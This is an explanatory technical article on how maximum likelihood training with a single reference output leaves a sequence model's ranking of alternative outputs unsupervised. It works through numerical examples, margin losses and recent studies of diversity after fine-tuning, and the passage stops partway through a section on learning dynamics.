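# The one-point target in maximum likelihood training of sequence models, and the unsupervised ranking of alternative outputs

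## What does maximum likelihood training ask a sequence model to do?

A sequence model is a program that takes an input, such as a news article or a question, and gives a probability to every output it could write in response. Translation systems, summarisers, image captioners and chatbots are all sequence models. Developers usually train these models by maximum likelihood. They collect inputs, pair each one with a single accepted answer, called the reference output, and adjust the model's parameters to make the reference outputs as probable as possible. Anything else the model could write for the same input is an alternative output, whether it is a good paraphrase, a sentence with one wrong name, or gibberish.

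Maximum likelihood training never compares alternative outputs with each other, but a trained model has to choose among them by their probabilities every time it generates an output. Researchers have worried about this since at least 2011, and the concern has had the name "one-point target" since 2022.

### Tokens, logits and softmax

A sequence model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It writes an output one token at a time. At each step the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, which can be any real number. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. This makes the probabilities positive and ensures they add up to one.

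*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Because the probabilities always sum to one, "all" can become more likely only if at least one other word becomes less likely.

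Whole outputs are harder, because there are so many of them. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, put a typical vocabulary at around 10,000 words or more and a typical sentence at 10 to 30 words. That makes at least 10⁴⁰ possible sentences at the short end and 10¹²⁰ at the long end, and no program can score them one by one. The chain rule of probability gets around this. For an input x and an output y made of tokens y₁ to yₙ,

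P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The product of an output's next-token probabilities is exactly its sequence probability. In the textbook's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and gives "the" a probability of 0.77 after "all", so the continuation "all the" has a sequence probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

### The loss

Training needs a number that measures how badly the model is doing. For sequence models that number is the cross-entropy between a target distribution q and the model's own distribution p:

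H(q, p) = −Σ q(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. In ordinary language model training, q is a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the token that comes next in the reference and a 0 everywhere else. The zeros remove every term but one, so the loss at that position is −log p of the correct token. If the reference continues with "all", the loss in the example is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. The loss would still be 0.82 if "the" and "that" swapped probabilities.

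Now add up the losses over a whole reference r with tokens r₁ to rₙ:

L = −Σ log P(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) = −log P(r | x)

The second step holds because the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities is the logarithm of their product, which by the chain rule is the probability of the whole reference. For the reference "all the", the two token losses are 0.82 and 0.26, which sum to 1.08, or −ln 0.34. Minimising cross-entropy token by token is therefore the same as maximising the probability of the complete reference.

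Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, write this loss as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. One distribution is the model's, and the other gives the reference a probability of 1 and every alternative a probability of 0. The divergence equals the loss exactly because a distribution with all its mass on one point has zero entropy. Elbayad, Besacier and Verbeek (2018), in *Token-level and sequence-level loss smoothing for RNN language models*, write out this identity for both tokens and whole sequences, and the divergence for a sequence is the sum of the divergences for its tokens. The one-hot vectors at the separate positions therefore amount to a single one-point target over complete outputs.

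Real models stay well short of that target. *Jais 3* (2026) reports the average training loss for a family of Arabic-centred language models just before they were converted into chat assistants. The loss was 1.22 for the smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, and 0.88 for the largest, with 375 billion. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct next token was about 0.30 for the smallest model and 0.41 for the largest.

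Training lowers the loss by taking small steps against its gradient. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a token's logit as the token's probability minus its target. With "all" as the correct token, the derivatives in the example are −0.56 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". A training step therefore raises the logit of "all" and lowers the other three, with the largest decrease for the most probable of them. The size of each change depends on the token's current probability, not on how good a substitute it would be for the correct token.

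### Generating text without the reference

The loss conditions each token's probability on the earlier tokens of the reference, regardless of what the model would have picked at those steps. This is called teacher forcing, which *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) credits to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) points out that teacher forcing follows from maximum likelihood and the chain rule.

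When the model is used, it has no reference and must continue from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Ranzato and colleagues called this mismatch with training exposure bias. It is a rival explanation for some of the faults that other researchers attribute to the one-point target.

The procedure for picking tokens is called decoding, and there are three common kinds:

- Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step.
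- Beam search keeps the few most probable partial outputs at each step and extends all of them, so it can find a probable sentence that begins with a less probable word.
- Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, often after dividing the logits by a "temperature" that makes the distribution sharper or flatter.

Jurafsky and Martin associate beam search with constrained tasks such as translation and call sampling the most common method for large language models. Beam search takes more computation than greedy decoding, in proportion to the number of partial outputs it keeps. Ranzato and colleagues put the usual gain at one or two points of BLEU, a score for the overlap between a translation and its reference.

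All of these methods favour outputs that the model gives high probability. They produce good text only to the extent that good outputs have high probabilities, so the order of the alternatives matters in practice. It matters most for beam search, which discards all but the most probable partial outputs at each step.

Checking that order requires a measure of quality that does not come from the model's probabilities. For summaries, the usual automatic measure is ROUGE, introduced by Lin (2004) in *ROUGE*, which counts the words, word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with human-written summaries, called references. The simplest version measures the share of the reference's words that appear in the candidate, the generated output being evaluated. If the reference is "Police arrested two men", the candidate "Police arrested two women" matches three words of four and scores 0.75.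 "Officers arrested a pair of men" matches only two and scores 0.5, even though it is the accurate one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe ROUGE as a rough proxy for quality. Much of the research on how models rank their outputs nevertheless uses ROUGE, so a "better" summary in that research often means one that shares more words with the reference.

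### The same loss in today's language models

Much of the early work on this subject concerned translation, captioning and summarisation models, but large language models are still trained with the same loss. Jurafsky and Martin divide their training into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning, it continues this training on prompts paired with reference responses. In preference alignment, it learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Pretraining and SFT both use cross-entropy. *Select and Improve* (2026) defines SFT as maximising the summed log probability of the responses given their prompts, and notes that this is standard token-level cross-entropy.

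Fine-tuning on conversations differs from pretraining mainly in which tokens count toward the loss. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of the language model Mellum 2. For the ordinary version, the developers computed the loss on the assistant's turns and masked everything else. For the version that reasons before it answers, they computed the loss only on the last assistant turn, including its reasoning trace. The reference output for this version is a final answer plus one particular line of reasoning, and the target gives no probability to any other reasoning, however sound.

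Most chat models are now trained further after SFT. Jais 3 went through a preference-based stage, which its paper, *Jais 3*, describes as correcting a failure that SFT had introduced, and then through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. A finished chatbot's probabilities therefore reflect several objectives, and evidence from a model trained only with maximum likelihood may not apply to it.

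### How the problem got its name

The complaint predates both its name and large-scale neural text generation. In July 2011, Volkovs, Larochelle and Zemel made it in *Loss-sensitive Training of Probabilistic Conditional Random Fields* about conditional random fields, a family of models that assign probabilities to structured outputs such as label sequences or rankings. They argued that the error measure for a task already orders all possible predictions, from perfect to adequate to bad, and that maximum likelihood ignores this order. Since a model will never put all its probability on the reference, they reasoned, the error measure might as well guide where the rest goes.

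They also conceded that the omission would probably do no harm with a large dataset and a model family that contains the true distribution, because maximum likelihood then converges on that distribution. Their case rested on the judgement that almost no practical problem meets these conditions. Later versions of the complaint tend to leave out this concession, which matters because it means the harm depends on the data and the model as well as the loss.

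Norouzi and colleagues applied the argument to neural translation and speech recognition in September 2016, writing that under maximum likelihood "all negative outputs are equally wrong". In May 2018 Elbayad and colleagues made nearly the same point and added a comparison with image classification. An all-or-nothing target is probably acceptable for sorting pictures into a few broad categories, but it becomes a problem when the possible outputs are practically unlimited and many of them mean almost the same thing.

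The alternatives are "equally wrong" in the sense that the target gives each of them zero probability, but during training the gradient pushes probable alternatives down harder than improbable ones. Volkovs and colleagues had already noted the equivalent fact for their models.

In September 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI listed several causes of the gap between likelihood and quality. One was that the maximum likelihood objective does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. Another was that the objective rewards a model for putting probability on every human demonstration, including the poor ones. A third was the shift from human text in training to the model's own text during generation.

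The term "one-point" target comes from *BRIO*, a summarisation paper by Liu, Liu and colleagues (March 2022). According to the paper, maximum likelihood training assumes a "deterministic (one-point) target distribution", in which an ideal model gives all its probability to the reference summary. *BRIO* criticises this target on two grounds. First, a model that fit it perfectly would give zero probability to every other summary, which makes no sense for a task with many acceptable answers. Second, the target does not specify which of two imperfect summaries should rank higher. *BRIO* therefore adds a loss that trains the model to order candidate summaries by ROUGE.

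The two claims are easy to confuse, but they can be answered in different ways. The first describes an extreme that working models do not reach, because nobody trains a summariser to zero loss on new articles. The second applies at any level of loss and is the one relevant to ranking.

Six months later, in September 2022, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues took up the term in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* and stated the second claim more carefully. They argued that if a dataset had many reference outputs for each input, the relative frequencies of those outputs could teach the model suitable probabilities. Most datasets for language generation have only one reference output per input. Models do learn to give plausible outputs a fairly high probability, but they "lack the direct supervision to compare such sequences" and have to rely on generalisation.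 Zhao and colleagues say that such a model's sequence probabilities are not "calibrated", meaning that they do not line up with quality. Calibration more commonly means agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

Later papers extend this complaint from summarisers to general language models. *EMO* (2023) applies it to single tokens, calls it "negative diversity ignorance", and uses synonyms of the correct word as the example. Xie and colleagues restated it for SFT in June 2026, arguing that a prompt may have several correct reasoning paths or phrasings, while the one-hot target treats each token of the demonstration as the only right one. They also object that the demonstrated token may itself be noisy or wrong. A flawless dataset would resolve the second objection, but with one response per prompt it would still contain no comparison between the alternatives.

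## Why does a single reference leave the order of the alternatives open?

In the earlier news article example, the reference summary R is "Police arrested two men". Summary A, "Officers arrested a pair of men", is an accurate paraphrase, while summary B, "Police arrested two women", is fluent but false. One model gives R, A and B probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15, and another gives them 0.50, 0.15 and 0.30. Both models give all other outputs combined a probability of 0.05.

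The first model ranks the paraphrase above the falsehood, and the second ranks them the other way round. Both models have the same loss on this example, −ln 0.50, or 0.693.

### Every split has the same loss

The loss on one example is −log P(R | x), which does not include the probabilities of A and B. All the alternatives together must have a probability of 1 − P(R | x), but any division of that total among them gives the same loss. A model that gave B the entire remaining 0.50 would also have a loss of 0.693.

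A lower loss reduces the total probability of the alternatives but doesn't determine how it is divided among them. At a loss of 0.01, the alternatives share about 1% of the probability, and B could still have nearly all of it. The division is fixed only at a loss of exactly zero, in the ideal model that Liu and colleagues object to. That model gives both A and B zero probability, so it wouldn't rank the paraphrase above the falsehood either.

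Statisticians call this property of the loss locality. A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is local if the grade depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that happened, and strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected grade only by stating the true probabilities. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, cite Bernardo's 1979 result that the logarithmic score is essentially the only rule with both properties when there are more than two possible outcomes. (With two outcomes, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so locality is no restriction.) Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, explain that this made the logarithmic score the default for text, because a rule that depended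 on the whole distribution would require a sum over every possible sentence.

Because the loss is strictly proper, training on many references for the same article would teach a model the order of the alternatives, which a single reference leaves open. Suppose a large group of people summarised the article and wrote R, A, B and something else in the proportions 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The average loss over their summaries would be 1.14 for the first model and 1.25 for the second, so training would favour the first. With one summary per article, this difference disappears. That order would reflect only frequency, though, so if people made the mistake in B more often than they chose the wording in A, the second model would have the lower average loss.

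Switching to a non-local score does not help by itself. The Brier score, in the form where lower is better, is the sum of all the squared probabilities minus twice the probability of the observed outcome. If "everything else" counts as one outcome, both models score −0.635, because exchanging A and B leaves the sum of squares unchanged. Giving A and B 0.225 each would score slightly better, at −0.646. The Brier score therefore depends on how the remaining probability is spread, but it rewards a flatter spread regardless of the order of A and B.

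*Complement Objective Training* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) alternates ordinary cross-entropy steps with steps that even out the probabilities of the wrong answers. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, this cut one network's average error from 7.56% to 6.99%, and it raised an English–Vietnamese translation score from 26.1 to 26.4 BLEU. Evening out these probabilities can make the correct answer stand out more, but if they were all equal, the model would rank A and B equally.

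### What one training step does

A loss can be equal for two models and still push them in different directions, so the gradient needs checking too. Treat each complete output for the moment as a single item with its own logit z. Substituting the softmax formula into the loss gives

L = −log p_R = −z_R + log Σ exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all outputs. Differentiating with respect to the logit of output k gives the same rule as for single tokens, probability minus target:

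∂L/∂z_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j) − 1[k = R] = p_k − 1[k = R]

The term 1[k = R] equals 1 for the reference and 0 for everything else. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the same simple case, then considers networks in which an update in one place also moves logits elsewhere.

A step of size 1 subtracts this gradient from the logits. In the first model, the logit of R rises by 0.50, that of A falls by 0.30 and that of B falls by 0.15. In the second model, A falls by 0.15 and B by 0.30. With "everything else" again counted as one item, the probabilities change as follows:

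| Output | First model, before | First model, after | Second model, before | Second model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (reference) | 0.50 | 0.674 | 0.50 | 0.674 |
| A (accurate paraphrase) | 0.30 | 0.182 | 0.15 | 0.106 |
| B (fluent falsehood) | 0.15 | 0.106 | 0.30 | 0.182 |
| Everything else | 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.05 | 0.039 |

The odds between the two alternatives shrink from 2 to 2 × exp(−0.15), or about 1.72, in both models. This narrows the better output's lead in the first model and the worse output's lead in the second. The numbers would be the same if A were the falsehood and B the paraphrase, so the step does not depend on which output is better.

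More steps on the same example do not correct the second model's mistake. After ten steps, R has a probability of about 0.93 in both models, and the alternative that started ahead is still about 1.35 times as likely as the other. In this simplified setting, steps of size 1 or less shrink the gap between the alternatives but can never reverse their order. A reversal would require p_A − p_B to exceed ln p_A − ln p_B, which is impossible because the logarithm has a slope greater than 1 for probabilities below 1.

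Giving the example more or less weight changes only the size of the step. Several recent variants of supervised fine-tuning multiply each token's loss by a weight w, often based on the model's current confidence. Xie and colleagues show that a weight between 0 and 1 is equivalent to a target that puts w on the reference token and distributes the remaining 1 − w according to the model's current probabilities. The second part contributes no gradient because the model already matches it. With a weight of 0.5, the step above would reduce the odds from 2 to 1.86 instead of 1.72.

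### What "unsupervised" means here

Maximum likelihood does affect the alternatives, because its gradient lowers the logits of all non-answer tokens. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, write that cross-entropy gives "no direct penalty or compensation for the logits of non-answer tokens". That describes the formula for the loss, in which those tokens have a coefficient of zero, but not the gradient.

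An identity from work on image classifiers separates what training controls from what it leaves open. Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation*, studied distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to match the probabilities of a larger "teacher". They split the divergence between a target distribution q and a model's distribution p into two parts:

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q_R versus the rest ‖ p_R versus the rest) + (1 − q_R) × KL(q among the alternatives ‖ p among the alternatives)

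The first part compares only the reference's probability with the combined probability of the alternatives. The second part rescales the alternatives' probabilities to sum to 1 and compares them. The weight of the second part is the probability that the target gives to the alternatives.

With a one-point target, q_R is 1 and the weight of the second part is zero, so training sets the total probability of the alternatives but leaves their relative probabilities unsupervised. If the target were instead 0.90 for R, 0.08 for A and 0.02 for B, the first part would still be equal for the two models, but the second part would add about 0.015 to the first model's loss and 0.056 to the second model's.

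The relative probabilities that a one-point target omits can hold useful information. Zhao, Cui and their co-authors trained students on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, and kept ordinary cross-entropy in every run. One student reached 72.50% accuracy without a teacher. Adding only the teacher's total probability for the wrong categories reduced that to 68.63%, while adding only the relative probabilities among those categories raised it to 74.26%. The relative probabilities evidently helped the student identify the right categories. Classifying images is very different from ranking summaries, but the experiment isolates the quantity that a one-point target omits. *LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for language models, between the total probability of the alternative tokens and how it is divided among them.

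### Two gaps in a token-by-token model

Real sequence models assign logits to next tokens, not to complete outputs, and the loss on R depends only on the logits at the prefixes of R. This creates two different gaps.

Suppose the first model arrives at its probabilities as follows. It starts with "Police" with probability 0.65 and "Officers" with probability 0.35. After "Police" it writes "arrested two" with probability 1, then "men" with probability 0.77 or "women" with probability 0.23. After "Officers" it completes sentence A with probability 0.86 and writes something else with probability 0.14. Multiplying along each path gives 0.50 for R, 0.30 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.05 for the rest.

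One gap arises at the prefixes of the reference, where training lowers the logits of the other next tokens in proportion to their probability. Here it lowers the logit of "Officers" by 0.35 and that of "women" by 0.23, although only "women" makes the summary false. After a step of size 1 on the token logits, the probability of A falls from 0.30 to 0.18, or by 40%, while that of B falls from 0.15 to 0.125, or by 16%. B, the false summary, falls less because training raises the probability of "Police", the first word it shares with the reference.

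So the symmetry of the previous calculation does not hold in a token-by-token model. How much probability an alternative loses depends on its own probability and on where it departs from the reference, and some alternatives even gain. If the model had started with a probability of 0.50 for "Police" and, at the last position, 0.05 for "women", the same kind of step would have raised the false summary "Police arrested two women" from 0.025 to 0.033. These changes do not depend on the quality of the alternative. Given the same probabilities, the paraphrase "Police arrested two males" would have changed by the same amount as the false summary.

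The loss on this example also doesn't depend on what the model predicts after an output diverges from the reference. The probability of A is the probability of "Officers" times the probability of the rest of the sentence given "Officers", and the loss doesn't include the second factor. The model could move its 0.86 from "arrested a pair of men" to "released a pair of men", or to nonsense, and the loss would still be 0.693.

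Most of the output space lies in this second gap. A ten-word reference has ten prefixes at which the loss applies, including the empty one. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 10³⁶ possible prefixes of up to nine words.

In *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization* (2016), Wiseman and Rush connect this to label bias, a known weakness of models that normalise their probabilities one token at a time. They point out that such models give the continuations of a wrong prefix as much total probability as the continuations of the right one. The next-token probabilities sum to 1 after "Officers", just as they do after "Police", and would do so even after a nonsensical word. The model can give a bad token a low probability, but it cannot then lower the total probability of the continuations.

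The second gap remains even if the SFT loss is rewritten so that the model's own distribution supplies the next tokens, because the prefixes still come from the reference. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) treats each prefix as a state and each possible next token as an action, as in reinforcement learning, and shows that the loss has an equivalent form of this kind. Zhao and colleagues, in their work on sequence likelihood, add that exposure bias makes the problem worse, since probability estimates are noisier for outputs that differ more from the training text.

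Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a language model with 350 million parameters, on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogues in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response. During training, the rejected responses became more probable along with the chosen ones and sometimes overtook them. They attribute this to the lack of a penalty in cross-entropy. The token-level arithmetic supports a narrower explanation. The loss does lower the probability of competing tokens at the prefixes of the chosen response, but a rejected response soon diverges from those prefixes, and from then on its probability changes with whatever the model learns from other dialogues.

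### Losses that only put the reference first

Margin losses can leave the same gap as cross-entropy. A margin loss drops to zero once the reference scores higher than its competitors by a set amount. Liu and colleagues argue that many such losses also assume a one-point target, because a model can satisfy them by placing the reference far above everything else, regardless of how it orders the other candidates.

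One of their examples, the method of Wiseman and Rush, replaces probabilities with unnormalised scores and runs beam search during training. At each step before the last, it adds a loss if the correct prefix doesn't beat the lowest-ranked prefix on the beam by a margin of 1. At the last step, the reference must beat the best incorrect output by the same margin. If R scores 3, A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the final loss is zero, and it remains zero if A and B swap scores. The method exposes the model to wrong prefixes, which helps with exposure bias and label bias, but it does not impose any order among the wrong outputs.

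Other margin losses are less indifferent than this. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, tested a version that compares every candidate with a pseudo-reference, the candidate with the best BLEU or ROUGE score. The required margin grows with the difference in cost, where cost is a measure of error such as 1 − BLEU:

L = Σ max[0, cost(u) − cost(u\*) − s(u\*) + s(u)]

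Here u\* is the pseudo-reference, u is each candidate in turn, and s is the model's score. Let R be the pseudo-reference with a cost of 0, and let A and B have costs of 0.2 and 0.8. If the model scores R at 1.0, A at 0.7 and B at 0.1, the loss is zero. If the scores of A and B are swapped, the loss is 0.5, because B's score is now too close to R's for such a bad output. The loss therefore favours the right order here, but if R scores 2.0, both orders give zero loss. Liu and colleagues' criticism therefore holds exactly for a fixed margin, whereas a cost-scaled margin gives some guidance until the reference outscores every alternative by the largest margin required.

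Placing the reference first can also destabilise training. Edunov and colleagues found that when they added the human reference to the set of candidates, the model could learn to give low probability to nearly everything while keeping the reference slightly ahead, which ruined the candidates it generated. Cross-entropy penalises such a model for the reference's low absolute probability, whereas a purely relative loss does not.

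Lowering the probability of a known bad output does not rank the others either. Suppose the second model, which gives the falsehood B a higher probability than the accurate paraphrase A, takes a step of size 1 to lower B's probability. The step reverses the sign of the earlier gradient, so the logit of every other output rises in proportion to that output's probability: R's by 0.50 and A's by only 0.15. After normalisation, R rises from 0.50 to 0.69, B falls from 0.30 to 0.12, and A falls slightly, from 0.150 to 0.145. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it is stronger when the penalised output was already improbable. The freed probability goes to whichever output was already most probable, so training against a false sentence can also make an accurate paraphrase less probable.

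## Can a model learn the alternatives from one example per input?

The loss on one example doesn't determine how the model ranks the alternatives, but the model uses the same parameters for thousands or millions of training examples. An alternative output for one article may closely resemble the reference for another. This supports the best objection to the one-point account, which is that the target usually isn't a single point over a whole population of examples.

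### The target over a population

Suppose that for an input x, people write the output y with frequency q(y | x). The average loss over all inputs and all the outputs people write for them is

E[−log P(y | x)] = E[H(q(· | x))] + E[KL(q(· | x) ‖ P(· | x))]

The model cannot change the entropy H, which measures how much people's outputs vary. The divergence is zero only when the model's distribution equals q, so the logarithmic score is strictly proper for each input separately. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recommend strictly proper rules for both fitting models and grading forecasts.

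This argument doesn't require any input to occur twice. Randomly chosen pairs of inputs and references give a fair estimate of the average on the left, even if every input in the sample is different.

Take 1,000 news articles so alike that their writers all faced the same choice between wording A and wording B. Each article has one reference summary. In 700 cases it is A, and in 300 it is B. If a model treats all the articles alike, it must give A the same probability p every time. The derivative of the loss with respect to A's logit is p − 1 when the reference is A and p when it is B, so the average is

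0.7 × (p − 1) + 0.3 × p = p − 0.7

Training settles at p = 0.7, where the average loss is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.611. The 1,000 one-point targets average to 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Because the model pools the examples, it ranks A above B even for the 300 articles whose reference was B.

A model with enough parameters to recognise every article can memorise which wording goes with each one and bring its training loss close to zero with one-point predictions. The model does badly on new articles. If it gives probability 0.99 to the wording it memorised for the most similar training article, that wording will match the new writer's choice 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and the model's average loss will be 1.94. The pooling model's loss on new articles is still 0.611.

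The one-point target thus arises from the finite sample, and how closely the model matches it depends on how the model generalises. Developers can discourage memorisation by stopping training when the loss on held-out examples stops falling.

The population argument requires a large dataset, as Volkovs and colleagues noted, and the dataset must include many examples of each kind of choice. If people write one output with probability 0.001 and another with probability 0.0005, about 22% of samples of 1,000 similar examples will contain neither. Learning the order of rare outputs therefore takes far more examples than learning the order of common ones.

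### Measuring the convergence

In September 2026, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested how far SFT brings a model's distribution towards the one its data came from. They measured diversity by collision probability, the chance that two outputs drawn independently for the same input are identical:

C(p) = Σ p(y)²

In the example, C is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. Its inverse, 1/C, is the effective number of choices, here 1.72. The ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by that of the target population. R is 1 when the model's diversity matches the population's, above 1 when the model repeats itself too much (mode collapse), and below 1 when it varies too much (over-dispersion). A one-point prediction has a collision probability of 1, so in the example its ratio is 1/0.58, or 1.72.

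To find out which way a model errs, Skobelev and colleagues imagine training it many times on fresh samples. Let b be the difference between the average fitted distribution and the target p. The expected ratio is then

E[R] = 1 + (variance + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b) / C(p)

The variance measures how much the fitted probabilities differ from one training run to the next. Both the variance and the squared bias ‖b‖² can only raise the ratio. The last term, 2 p·b, can have either sign. It is positive when the errors tend to add probability to outputs that are already common in the population.

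The two-wording example shows that limited data can leave a model on either side of the target. If a memorising model puts all its probability on A for 70% of new articles and on B for the rest, its average prediction is correct and b is zero. The variance is 0.42, and the expected ratio is 1 + 0.42/0.58, or 1.72. An untrained model that gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each has no variance, a squared bias of 0.08 and a last term of −0.16. Its ratio is 0.86, so it is too diverse.

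The paper's main theorem limits the size of the error:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the population's distribution and q is the model's. The proof starts from the fact that a collision probability is an average over pairs of outputs. Its values under p and q can therefore differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions of pairs. Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the divergence between the distributions of pairs. The divergence for a pair of independent draws is twice that for one draw.

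The divergence also equals the model's average loss minus the lowest possible loss. In the example, a loss of 0.621 instead of 0.611 would mean a divergence of about 0.01, so the collision gap could be at most 0.1.

However, collision probability does not measure whether a model ranks the outputs in the right order. A model that gave A 0.3 and B 0.7 would have the same collision probability as the population and a ratio of exactly 1. Changing the sampling temperature would not correct the model's order. Skobelev and colleagues prove that applying a temperature to whole outputs multiplies all their log-odds by the same factor, which preserves their order.

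The KL divergence between the true distribution and the model limits which outputs the model can rank in the wrong order. By Pinsker's inequality, the gap between two outputs' probabilities in the model can differ from the true gap by at most √(2 × KL). If the divergence is 0.01, the model must correctly order any two outputs whose true probabilities differ by more than 0.14. This guarantee is useful for a short list of options but not for complete sentences, whose individual probabilities are usually far smaller than 0.14.

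The theorem's bound also gets weaker as outputs get longer. The divergence for a whole output is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, so an average of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens comes to 2. The theorem then limits the gap between the collision probabilities to 1.41, which is no constraint because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

### Synthetic languages, surveys and programs

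Skobelev and colleagues ran three experiments. For the first, they built two artificial languages in which they knew the true probability of every next token. They then trained 10,000 small transformers per language, 100 at each of 100 dataset sizes.

In one language, each token depended on the 16 before it, and the same 16-token context almost never occurred twice. This isolates the case of one example per input, because a model could learn about the alternatives in a context only from other contexts. The models, which started from random parameters, were too diverse on average with the smallest dataset and too repetitive with most of the larger datasets.

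In the other language, the models started out strongly biased towards 32 common tokens. After training on 500 examples, their collision probability averaged about 4.5 times the target, mostly because the runs differed so much. In both languages, training on more data brought diversity closer to the target. A tighter version of the bound held in all 150,000 contexts the researchers checked, though the error was typically only 14% of the maximum it allowed.

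The second experiment used answers from two US opinion surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, and from the World Values Survey. Each prompt contained a description of a person's demographic group and a multiple-choice question, and the reference was the letter one respondent from that group had chosen. The researchers fine-tuned four chat models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and compared the models' probabilities for the options with the answers of groups of at least 60 people.

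Before fine-tuning, three of the models were too repetitive on every survey, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started between 0.99 and 1.10. A small amount of fine-tuning made it more repetitive, raising its ratio to 2.22 on the General Social Survey, but more data reversed this. With early stopping and more than about 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

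That threshold is good evidence of pooling. The General Social Survey evaluation covered 18,270 combinations of question and group, so 3,000 examples could have included at most one in six of them. The models must have learned most of the answer distributions from other questions and groups.

The surveys also provide some evidence about order. Training on all the data, between 1.5 and 4.7 million answers per survey, reduced the median total variation distance between model and human answers from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. At a distance of 0.1, two options can be in the wrong order only if their human frequencies differ by 0.2 or less. The median distances were larger, 0.19 to 0.28, for respondents whose answers the researchers had used neither for training nor for early stopping. Part of that distance is sampling noise, because those comparisons often used only a handful of answers per group.

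The third experiment moved from single letters to whole programs. CodeNet is a collection of human solutions to programming problems. Identical programs are too rare to count, so the researchers measured how similar two programs' structures were, using the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. Fine-tuning moved the median ratio towards 1 for all four models:

| Model's starting point | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
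|---|---|---|
| Far too repetitive | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Slightly too repetitive | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Too diverse | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Far too diverse | 0.74 | 0.92 |

These results are weaker evidence about learning from one example per input, because CodeNet has about 1.8 million accepted Python solutions to some 3,100 problems, or nearly 600 references per problem on average. The comparison also leaves out programs that do not parse. For one model, only 13.5% of the programs parsed before fine-tuning, compared with 89.7% afterwards. Two programs with similar structures may also differ in whether they work.

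In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned nine models and found that SFT narrows the range of outputs, which seems to conflict with Skobelev and colleagues' conclusion. They attribute the narrowing to models neglecting patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of what they learned in pretraining. Much of the conflict arises because Skobelev and colleagues compare a model with the people whose answers it learned from, while Klypa and Cherednichenko compare it with itself before fine-tuning. A model that faithfully imitates a narrow dataset would match those people but produce less varied outputs than it did before. A model that neglects rare patterns falls short on both comparisons, and the theory predicts this neglect for the small, curated datasets common in SFT.

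### When similar examples mislead

Pooling helps when similar inputs call for similar outputs, but a model may treat examples as similar for reasons unrelated to quality. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied how a training step on one example changes a model's predictions elsewhere. For a small step on input x with reference y, the change at another input x′ is approximately

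Δ log P(· | x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

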